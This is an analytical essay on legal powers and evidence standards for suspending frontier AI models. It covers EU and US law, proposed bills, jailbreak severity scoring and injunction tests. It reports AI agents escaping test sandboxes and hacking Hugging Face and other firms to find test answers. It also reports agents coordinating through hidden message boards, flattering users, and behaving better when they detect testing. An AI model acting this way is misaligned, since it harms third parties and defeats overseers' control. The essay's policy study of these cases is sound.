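The initial suspicion needs little support, but a ban requires a finding that the system breaks the rules, and for many products those rules do not yet apply. According to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex (2024), the procedure covers three groups: high-risk systems, systems used for prohibited practices, and risky systems that breach transparency duties. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, as Cornelißen notes. Until then, an authority will struggle to show that a system used in hiring or education, for example, breaches requirements that its provider does not yet have to meet. Article 79 is therefore of little use against such a product for now, though other laws may still let the authority act.

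### The US government and export controls

The June 12 letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify a particular company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that new regulations normally involve. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

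The letter cited two legal provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review found the second citation odd, since the order applied to foreigners from any country and the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

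Neither provision tests whether a model is safe to leave in use. How important a technology is to national security does not depend on how good its safeguards are, so the Amazon report was only indirectly relevant to what the law required. The report could support the claim that foreign users might get hold of sensitive abilities, but the letter contained neither that argument nor a standard of proof. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless" and said it was based on contested technical facts.

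#### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law also requires an export, and sending model weights abroad would clearly qualify. Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule. Commerce needed to show that Anthropic would be "releasing" Fable 5 each time the model answered a foreign user's prompt.

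The regulations do not fit that claim well. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and that "merely seeing an item briefly" may not be one either. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Harvard Law Review argues that a person using a hosted model is in much the same position as a cloud customer, because the model's inner workings stay on the provider's servers.

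The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If a rival can extract a model's abilities this way, access to the model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. But a skilled engineer can similarly sometimes work backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the human-readable source code, and the deemed export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive but not decisive, because the rule explicitly excludes object code but not a model's answers.

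Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make. The regulations define technology to include "information necessary" for developing or using controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such a tool might therefore be controlled technology, and Anthropic clearly releases its models' answers to users. This argument fits the danger much better because it concerns what the models give people, but it fits the June order worse because the letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled answers. To justify a total ban on foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the controlled answers, which the two sides disputed.

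In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. That is reasonable evidence, though legislators sometimes pass bills only to remove doubt about what the law covers.

The order had its firmest legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but that part was also the least useful. Those employees probably received controlled technology, or would have if the weights were on the control list. But a ban limited to them would have let every customer keep using the model while shutting out some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

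Commerce had no easy alternative under other American laws. In May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that put model weights on the export control list. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. According to Harvard Law Review, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23 and raised several of these arguments. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may not rule on the main question.

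Anyone who orders a suspension under this law should therefore expect two separate disputes, one over the danger and one over their legal authority to act. Strong evidence of danger would not make up for a lack of legal authority. Even if Commerce won the dispute over its authority, the public would still not know what evidence Commerce would need for the next suspension.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

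Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and then determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count:

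- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

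Only the trigger for deaths and damage requires actual harm. The others treat certain behaviour as a warning that worse may follow. This is sensible when the danger might be irreversible, but it makes the quality of the evidence more important. Investigators can count deaths, but it is much harder to establish that a model concealed an "intention" rather than producing a misleading record by accident.

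The loss-of-control trigger is also broad. One of the bill's examples is a model that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions in a high-stakes setting. A coding agent that deletes a hospital's database while trying to tidy it up might qualify, although most engineers would call that a bad bug. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that the remedy be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". In the hospital example, that might mean suspending one function until the developer repairs it.

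The bill is narrow in another respect, because the incident must already have occurred, and must have occurred outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses in a controlled setting) or other structured testing. The Amazon researchers were testing Fable 5, so their results would probably not have permitted an order. Nor would the suspicion that a China-linked group had access to Mythos, because the bill's triggers concern what a model does, not who has obtained it. The case is harder when a model escapes a test into the real world. The developer would argue that everything happened during testing, and the government would argue that a test is no longer controlled once the model has broken into someone else's computers.

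The bill would make Homeland Security consider requiring companies to build a graduated system that applies when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". The system could slow the model down, disable one ability, move dependent services to an older version, or suspend the model. A credible risk might be enough for these company measures, but a government order would require that an incident has happened. The bill does not specify how sure the Secretary must be that it happened.

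Its rules apply only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and the computing power used to develop the model cost more than $100 million. Homeland Security could revise these definitions. Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on finding that its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the bill covers internal use, it avoids the European uncertainty about unreleased models.

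A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping someone build or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control.

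The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so only the risk must be present or impending, and the disaster itself could be years away. A model that might help someone make a weapon in 2030 arguably presents that risk today. A court might read "imminent" more strictly because the bill reserves the power for emergencies, but a developer would be unwise to depend on that.

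The bill nearly makes added capability part of the test, but it leaves unclear whether help available from other AI models counts as publicly available. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "assistance that is not publicly available". A separate exclusion covers information that anyone can find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). If a developer shows, as Anthropic did after the June order, that rival models on public sale can do the same thing, it could argue that the assistance is publicly available. The government could answer that the exclusion deliberately disregards what other AI models provide, since otherwise developers could use one dangerous model to justify keeping another on sale. The government's reading fits the exclusion better, but it could have the strange result that officials suspend one model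 while equally capable rivals stay on sale.

The bill also sets out what evidence the Secretary needs at each stage:

1. A provisional order requires a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can issue it before completing any technical assessment.
2. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
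3. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, it must also include an assessment that applies them.

The bill puts the burden of proof on the government, as the usual rule would, but it does not define "adequate evidence." Judges already disagree about what "reasonable suspicion" means, and they would have no more guidance here. The phrase must require more than a bare allegation, and its use for a provisional order suggests that it requires less than proof that the danger is more likely than not. Commerce and the courts would have to decide where between those two the standard lies.

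The emergency test also does not include what users would lose. In ordinary assessments, a model is acceptable under the bill if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. The finding for an emergency order covers only the risk. The Secretary "may" issue an order and can consider the benefits, but the bill does not require this.

Some of the evidence would come from private auditors. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, to examine how they manage catastrophic risks. An auditor that concluded that a model fell short in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. This resembles the third-party assessment that Amodei wanted, although the Secretary could still act without such an assessment.

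Under these rules, the NSA's reported opinion about Fable's guardrails might have supported a provisional order in June. A final order would have been harder to justify, because it would have required a written finding connecting the minor flaws in the Amazon tests to a cyberattack causing mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

#### What would happen to other powers

The FRONTIER Act would be the only authority under which federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export letter for that purpose, though it might still use one for a different stated purpose, such as keeping technology from a foreign military. If the letter gave no reasons, like the one in June, a developer would have difficulty proving the government's purpose.

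The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose frontier risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Emergency suspension is not on that list, and the exclusive route binds only federal officials. A state could therefore argue that it may still let its own authorities suspend models. Developers would contest that, since they could face a different test in every state.

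### The tests compared

| Who decides | Trigger | Standard of proof | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under the Code of Practice | Risks are no longer acceptable | None given; the company judges first | No |
| European Commission, under Article 93 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall is "necessary and appropriate" | None given | No |
| European Commission, by interim measure | Urgent risk of serious damage, together with an infringement | Prima facie for the infringement; none given for the danger | No |
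| National authority in the EU, under Article 79 | The system breaks the Act's requirements and the operator has not corrected it | "Sufficient reason to consider" it a risk before evaluating; none given for the breach | No |
| US Commerce Department, under export control law | Emerging technology essential to national security, or a military-intelligence use | None stated in the June letter | No |
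| US Secretary of Homeland Security, under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | None given | Only for the trigger based on deaths or damage |
| US Secretary of Commerce, by provisional order under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | "Preliminary determination"; "adequate evidence" if the developer seeks a hearing | No |
| US Secretary of Commerce, by final order under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding with its factual basis; no level of certainty given | No |

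## Judging the first reports of danger

Several of these powers let an official act on an early report, so careful checking matters a great deal. There is usually time on the first day to find out whether the report is true and whether the model did anything people couldn't already do with other tools, though rarely enough to establish how dangerous the model is.

### What each kind of report proves

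| Kind of report | What it proves, if true | What it leaves open | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | Someone suffered a loss and a model was involved | Whether the model made the difference | Match the victim's records with the provider's logs |
| Near miss | The model can start to cause harm under some conditions | Whether customers ever create those conditions | Find out what stopped it |
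| Demonstrated jailbreak | A safeguard failed at least once | How much the technique unlocks | Give the same task to a weaker model |
| Capability test | The model can do the task in the test's setup | Whether a customer could get the same result | Rerun the test with the public safeguards on |
| Pattern of user complaints | Users have noticed a fault | How common and how harmful it is | Send the same prompts to the previous version |
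| Insider's or competitor's warning | Someone with relevant knowledge says there is a problem | Whether there is one | Ask for the prompts, answers or internal records |

Reports of harm that has already occurred are the most persuasive, but the model may have contributed very little to that harm. Suppose a gang encrypts a hospital's records, demands a ransom, and turns out to have used a chatbot. If the provider's logs show that the chatbot only translated the ransom note, suspending it would do almost nothing to prevent the next attack. If the chatbot found the way into the hospital's network, the case for suspension is much stronger.

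A lack of reported harm doesn't prove that a model has done none, because those affected may not have noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Two of the three had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that separates AI "incidents", which caused harm, from "hazards", which could have. A break-in that does no lasting damage is hard to classify. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classifies the three break-ins on the basis that a malfunction directly caused unauthorised access. When deciding whether to suspend a model, the label matters less than what ended the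 event. It is partly good news if a safeguard stopped the model, but if an engineer only noticed by chance, the next event may go further.

A demonstrated jailbreak is weak evidence on its own that a model is dangerous, because every model can be jailbroken, including harmless ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, which Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published in June 2026.

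Developers often run capability tests with the safeguards off to find the most a model can do. The results can overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but may be about right for someone who has stolen the weights or found a universal jailbreak. Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when the model detects signs that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would with real users.

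User complaints are useful for finding faults that no tester thought to look for, but they are a poor measure of how common a fault is, since one popular screenshot can send hundreds of people looking for the same fault.

Insiders may know things that outsiders cannot find out, and competitors have the expertise to recognise a real fault. Either may also gain from a suspension. Amazon, whose warning led to the June 2026 order, had invested in Anthropic but also builds its own models, so it could have lost or gained from a suspension. An official should ask about such interests and request the exact prompts and answers, because the honesty of the person who reported the result hardly matters if anyone can repeat it.

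Confidentiality agreements can stop researchers from handing that material over. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the reporting programme that Anthropic set up after the suspension, because it doesn't require a confidentiality agreement and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other developers. But the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and Anthropic has no equivalent for biological or chemical jailbreaks.

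### Checking a report within hours

The first step is to reproduce the result, using the same prompts, settings and version of the model. The tester should also record the number of attempts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If 50 attempts all fail, the technique probably works less than about 6 percent of the time. (Dividing three by the number of failures gives an approximate upper limit with 95 percent confidence.) A low success rate is reassuring only if an attacker can't easily make many attempts. A technique that works 2 percent of the time has about an 87 percent chance of working at least once in 100 tries, and an attacker may be able to automate those tries.

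Next, the tester should give the same task to weaker models, rival models and ordinary software tools to see whether the deployed model adds any capability. If they all succeed, the report has shown little new danger. The tester should then try harder tasks of the same kind, especially ones that the weaker models fail. Anthropic's comparison after the June order did not include this step.

It also helps to compare how hard the models are to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. If a rival of similar ability is cheaper to jailbreak, suspending only the reported model may send attackers to the rival.

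The provider can search its logs for people who have already used the technique, but finding nothing is weak evidence if the search missed relevant records. When Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling records for the evaluation organisation METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. An official should therefore ask which records the provider left out. For downloaded copies of an open-weight model, the developer normally has no logs to search.

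A provider under threat of suspension has an interest in the outcome, so a second laboratory should repeat the important tests. Its result is stronger evidence if it designs some of the tests itself, since two laboratories running the same flawed test will make the same mistake. An outside laboratory that rushes to confirm a danger could also cause the harm it is looking for. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without cyber safeguards.

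These checks suggest a rough grading of the evidence, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Allegation.** Someone reports a danger but provides nothing that others can test.
2. **Reproduced behaviour.** Someone else gets the same result from the version in public use.
3. **Added capability.** Weaker models, rivals and ordinary tools fail at the same task.
4. **Actual use.** Logs or victims' records show that the behaviour is already causing harm or that someone is trying to exploit it.

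The grades measure how well the evidence supports a claim, not how severe the claimed harm is. An untested allegation about a biological weapon deserves faster checking than a report of an insult that testers have thoroughly reproduced. Actual use of a model's output can also be trivial if the output adds nothing to what the person could already do, as with the translated ransom note.

### The proposed scale for jailbreaks

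Because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies after the June suspension. In July Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

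- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. Unreliable answers lower the score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell good ones from bad.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
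- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential scores zero.

Assessors add up the points to get a provisional level. They can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if there is no quick fix or if the model has found a critical new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

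Two hypothetical cases illustrate this. In the mild case, a student gets a model to write a simple password-guessing script by asking it to play a computing teacher. In the serious case, a short preamble to the prompt gets the model to find previously unknown flaws in bank and hospital software and write working attacks.

| Criterion | Password script | Attacks on banks and hospitals |
|---|---|---|
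| Capability gain | Zero: a web search finds the same script | Highest: no other available tool can do it, and it greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Low: one kind of script | High: most kinds of software |
| Ease of weaponisation | High: works first time | High: works first time |
| Discoverability | High: on a public forum | High: on a public forum |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic gave a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and a CJS-0 rating to a textbook attack on a database. Both techniques are public and easy to use, and the difference in rating comes mainly from how much capability each one adds.

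A jailbreak's severity score can go out of date as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but the same result would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. An official who relies on a score to justify a suspension should therefore have the score recalculated as rival models improve.

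The discoverability score can also change suddenly. If the researcher in the grave case had told only the developer, the technique would score zero for discoverability, though it would be just as powerful. That score makes sense when deciding how quickly to act, but someone else may find the same technique or leak it.

The most important criticism of the four criteria is that they leave out how the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber compares the draft with CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws, which doesn't measure whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. Partly for this reason, the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines. A jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot, but Anthropic's basic score would be the same for both. Assessors can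 raise the score to account for this, but the draft doesn't instruct them to check how the model is deployed.

Resilient Cyber also objects to developers owning the scale on which others will judge them. It would prefer the work to merge with independent efforts such as AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that Resilient Cyber's writer helped found. Developers do have a conflict of interest, but the rule against lowering a score limits their ability to play down a bad result. The risk of bias is greater in the original scoring, particularly in the developer's choice of which other tools to compare.

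In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, and the objection about ownership applies to this system too.

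Anthropic's draft doesn't set a level at which anyone should suspend a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises only to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity. Even a jailbreak with a low score of CJS-0 could count towards a suspension under the proposed FRONTIER Act, because the draft's scale treats help from other AI models as already available, while the bill may disregard that help.

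### OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, where they attack software to retrieve a hidden answer. The models had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a tool that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

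OpenAI (2026) first described the event on July 21 and mentioned no earlier warnings. Its fuller account in August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), showed that there had been several:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package tool as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents using the message board to move through the network. Those on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.
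- On July 4, heavy use by the agents caused the package tool to fail. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it, and testing resumed.
- By July 8, the agents were online again and had a new message board. They were running code on Hugging Face's servers three days later.

Each warning was a near miss in which something other than a working safeguard limited the damage. The staff who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. If anyone had put the reports together, they would have had good reason to stop the tests before the break-in.

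OpenAI now requires responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible rule for an internal test, where a pause mostly just delays researchers. For a public model with millions of users, every such alert that took longer than half an hour to explain would lead to a suspension.

#### What it showed about a model already in use

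An internal research model did most of the hacking, and OpenAI deactivated it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in public use, also took part. Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had reduced Sol's refusals for the test and left out the classifiers that protect the public version. The incident therefore showed that Sol had the ability to help attack a real company, but not that a customer could make the public version do so.

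OpenAI later tested how much its public safeguards would have helped. It found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and even a much lower rate could lead to break-ins when a very large number of people use the model.

The circumstances were also unusual, because few customers give a model an apparently impossible hacking task and let it keep trying for days. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI kept its products available throughout, which was reasonable on the published evidence, provided it also searched customers' logs for the same techniques. If someone had found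 a universal jailbreak for Sol at the same time, the case for restricting Sol's hacking abilities would have been much stronger.

#### What came out by September

Other developers soon found similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed three on July 30, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says its own Claude models breached three companies during cyber tests*. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by raising its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low".

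Cornelißen records that on September 5 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. On September 11, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. OpenAI had said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. That may still be true, but the later disclosures show that a company's first account can be incomplete even when the company is cooperating.

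Together, these incidents were strong evidence against testing powerful models with weak containment and reduced safeguards, but weaker evidence against any one public model, since models from several developers had behaved similarly under such conditions. OpenAI mainly responded by pausing training on its latest models intended for release and tightening its test environments, which fit this evidence fairly well.

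### The flattering GPT-4o update

A less dramatic case shows how useful ordinary complaints can be. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with nearly anything they said. People posted screenshots in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication.

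In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The results of its standard tests had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery. It had also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. People often enjoy flattery, so the fault probably improved the trial's results. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

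The complaints didn't show how often the model gave dangerous advice, or whether following it had harmed anyone. But they were easy to check, because OpenAI could compare the new version's answers with the old one's. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI didn't need much evidence to justify this, since users kept a working chatbot and lost only a three-day-old update.

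## Irreparable harm and the tests courts use for injunctions

Judges often have to decide as quickly as OpenAI did about GPT-4o, with much more at stake on both sides. For example, a factory's neighbours may ask a court to stop it discharging a chemical before anyone knows whether the chemical is harmful. If the judge refuses, the chemical may kill fish before the trial, but if the judge agrees, the factory may close over a chemical that turns out to be safe. Preliminary injunctions exist for such cases, and their rules are the most developed in law for acting before the facts are settled.

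### The Navy sonar case

American federal courts take their test for injunctions from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had sued the Navy over sonar training off southern California, which they said injured whales and dolphins. They argued that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. A trial judge imposed six restrictions, and the Navy challenged two. One of the two required crews to switch off the sonar if they spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, instead of the Navy's own limit of 200.

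The Court held that anyone who wants a preliminary injunction must establish four things:

1. They are likely to win the case in the end.
2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours them.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and required that the harm be "likely," though it did not specify how probable that is.

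The last two factors decided the case. The appeals court had calculated from the Navy's own figures that the training would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals, although the Navy said nobody had documented one there in 40 years. The Supreme Court held that the Navy's need for realistic practice against submarines outweighed any such harm, and it lifted both restrictions. It relied heavily on senior officers' statements about how the restrictions would spoil the training. But it added that military interests do not always prevail.

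The Court also considered it a significant failure that the trial judge had not reconsidered how much harm would remain with the four unchallenged restrictions in force. Similarly, anyone who wants an AI model switched off should have to show that serious harm would remain likely even with a better filter or a block on one function.

The Court also pointed out that the groups' claim was about a missing document, and that this was no reason to stop the training while the Navy wrote it. Many of a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act are to assess and document risks. A developer that has neglected one of these duties could argue for a deadline instead of a suspension, though the argument is weaker if nobody can judge the model's safety without the missing assessment.

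The requirement that harm be "likely" works poorly when the feared event is rare but terrible. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of helping someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths, but a strict judge would call the harm unlikely and refuse the injunction. The plaintiffs could reply that the Court thought it relevant that sonar training was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". A frontier model released last week comes fairly close to that description. But the Court was discussing a law meant to produce information about the environment, so a judge might not apply the remark to AI.

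Lower courts have sometimes read "likely" more loosely when nobody could undo the harm. In *Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011), several states wanted to close shipping locks near Chicago to keep Asian carp, an invasive fish, out of the Great Lakes. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a "non-trivial chance" of an invasion as enough for the second factor. It still refused the injunction, because closing the locks would be costly and government agencies were already working to keep the carp out.

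### The sliding scale, and the English and European tests

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in the sonar case, argued for a sliding scale on which a very strong legal case could make up for a lower likelihood of harm. Some American courts keep a different sliding scale, which relaxes the first factor. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a dispute over logging in a burnt Montana forest, the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs need only raise "serious questions" about the law if the balance of hardship tips sharply in their favor. They must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the injunction is in the public interest. The Second Circuit has kept a similar rule, while the Fourth Circuit abandoned its own after the sonar decision.

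The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most leading American developers are based. Few people can show that they will probably win under an AI law that no court has interpreted, but it is easy to raise a serious question about one. The sliding scale therefore helps both a group that wants to stop a model and a developer that wants to overturn an order.

English courts set an even lower first hurdle. In *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), the owner of a patent on surgical stitches that dissolve in the body wanted to stop a rival from launching its own. The Court of Appeal refused because the owner had not made out a prima facie case. The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that decision and set out these steps:

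1. Is there a serious question to be tried?
2. If the applicant won at trial, would money adequately compensate it for the wait? If so, and the other side could pay, the court normally refuses the injunction.
3. If not, would money adequately compensate the other side for a mistaken injunction? The applicant normally has to promise to pay such compensation.
4. If money would not be enough for either side, which course would cause less hardship?
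5. If that is evenly balanced, the court should generally keep things as they are.

Lord Diplock, who gave the leading speech, thought delaying a launch generally does less damage than interrupting an established business. By his reasoning, suspending a model as new as Fable 5 was easier to justify than suspending one that hospitals had relied on for a year.

A company that asks an EU court to suspend a European Commission order must show a prima facie case and urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The court also balances the interests involved. The company must prove harm to itself, so a developer could not establish urgency by pointing to its customers' losses, though the court may consider them when balancing interests. Financial loss rarely qualifies as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently change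 its market position.

The most instructive European example is the 1996 ban on British beef exports. In March of that year, the British government announced a probable link between BSE, a brain disease in cattle, and a fatal human disease, and the European Commission imposed the ban. The United Kingdom asked the European Court of Justice to suspend it. Scientists had not proved the link, but the Court refused in July because the damage to farmers could not outweigh a serious danger to public health. A developer challenging a suspension in the EU should expect similar reasoning if the Commission has credible evidence of a threat to life.

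The Commission's emergency power over AI models is slightly easier to use than its older power under EU competition law. Competition law lets the Commission order interim measures where competition is at risk of "serious and irreparable damage". The AI rules of August 2026 require only a risk of "serious damage", so the Commission could act against harm that might later be repaired with money.

### Which harms are irreparable

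Harm is irreparable when later money or correction cannot adequately make up for it. Even a billion-dollar loss is repairable if a solvent company can be made to pay for it. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against the federal government, held in *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985) that the harm must also be certain rather than theoretical, and must result directly from the action the applicant wants to stop. If an attacker could get the same help from another model, suspending this one would not prevent the attack, so the harm would fail the requirement of direct causation.

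Courts normally treat lost money as repairable. One exception is a loss that threatens the existence of the business. Another is a loss the victim has no legal way to recover, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The US government is immune from most claims for damages, so a developer that loses revenue because of a federal order will usually satisfy the second factor. That makes the factor less useful for telling good challenges from bad ones.

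| Harm | Can money or correction repair it? | Can suspending a hosted model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | No | Yes, if the attacker still needs the model |
| Stolen data | Partly: people can change a password but not their medical history | Only further thefts |
| Escaped weights | No: nobody can find and delete every copy | Perhaps before the theft, but not after it |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge | No | Only for what the model has not yet revealed |
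| Many small harms | In theory, but few victims will trace the cause or sue | Yes |
| Lost revenue | Usually, but rarely when a US government order caused it | No: suspension causes this harm |

Irreparable harm is not always a reason to suspend a model. If its weights could be stolen, the danger is a strong reason to restrict any access a thief might use. Once they have been stolen, switching off the hosted model hurts customers and leaves the thief's copy running. Suspension then helps only if the hosted model is aiding the thief, for instance by answering questions that reveal how to use the copy.

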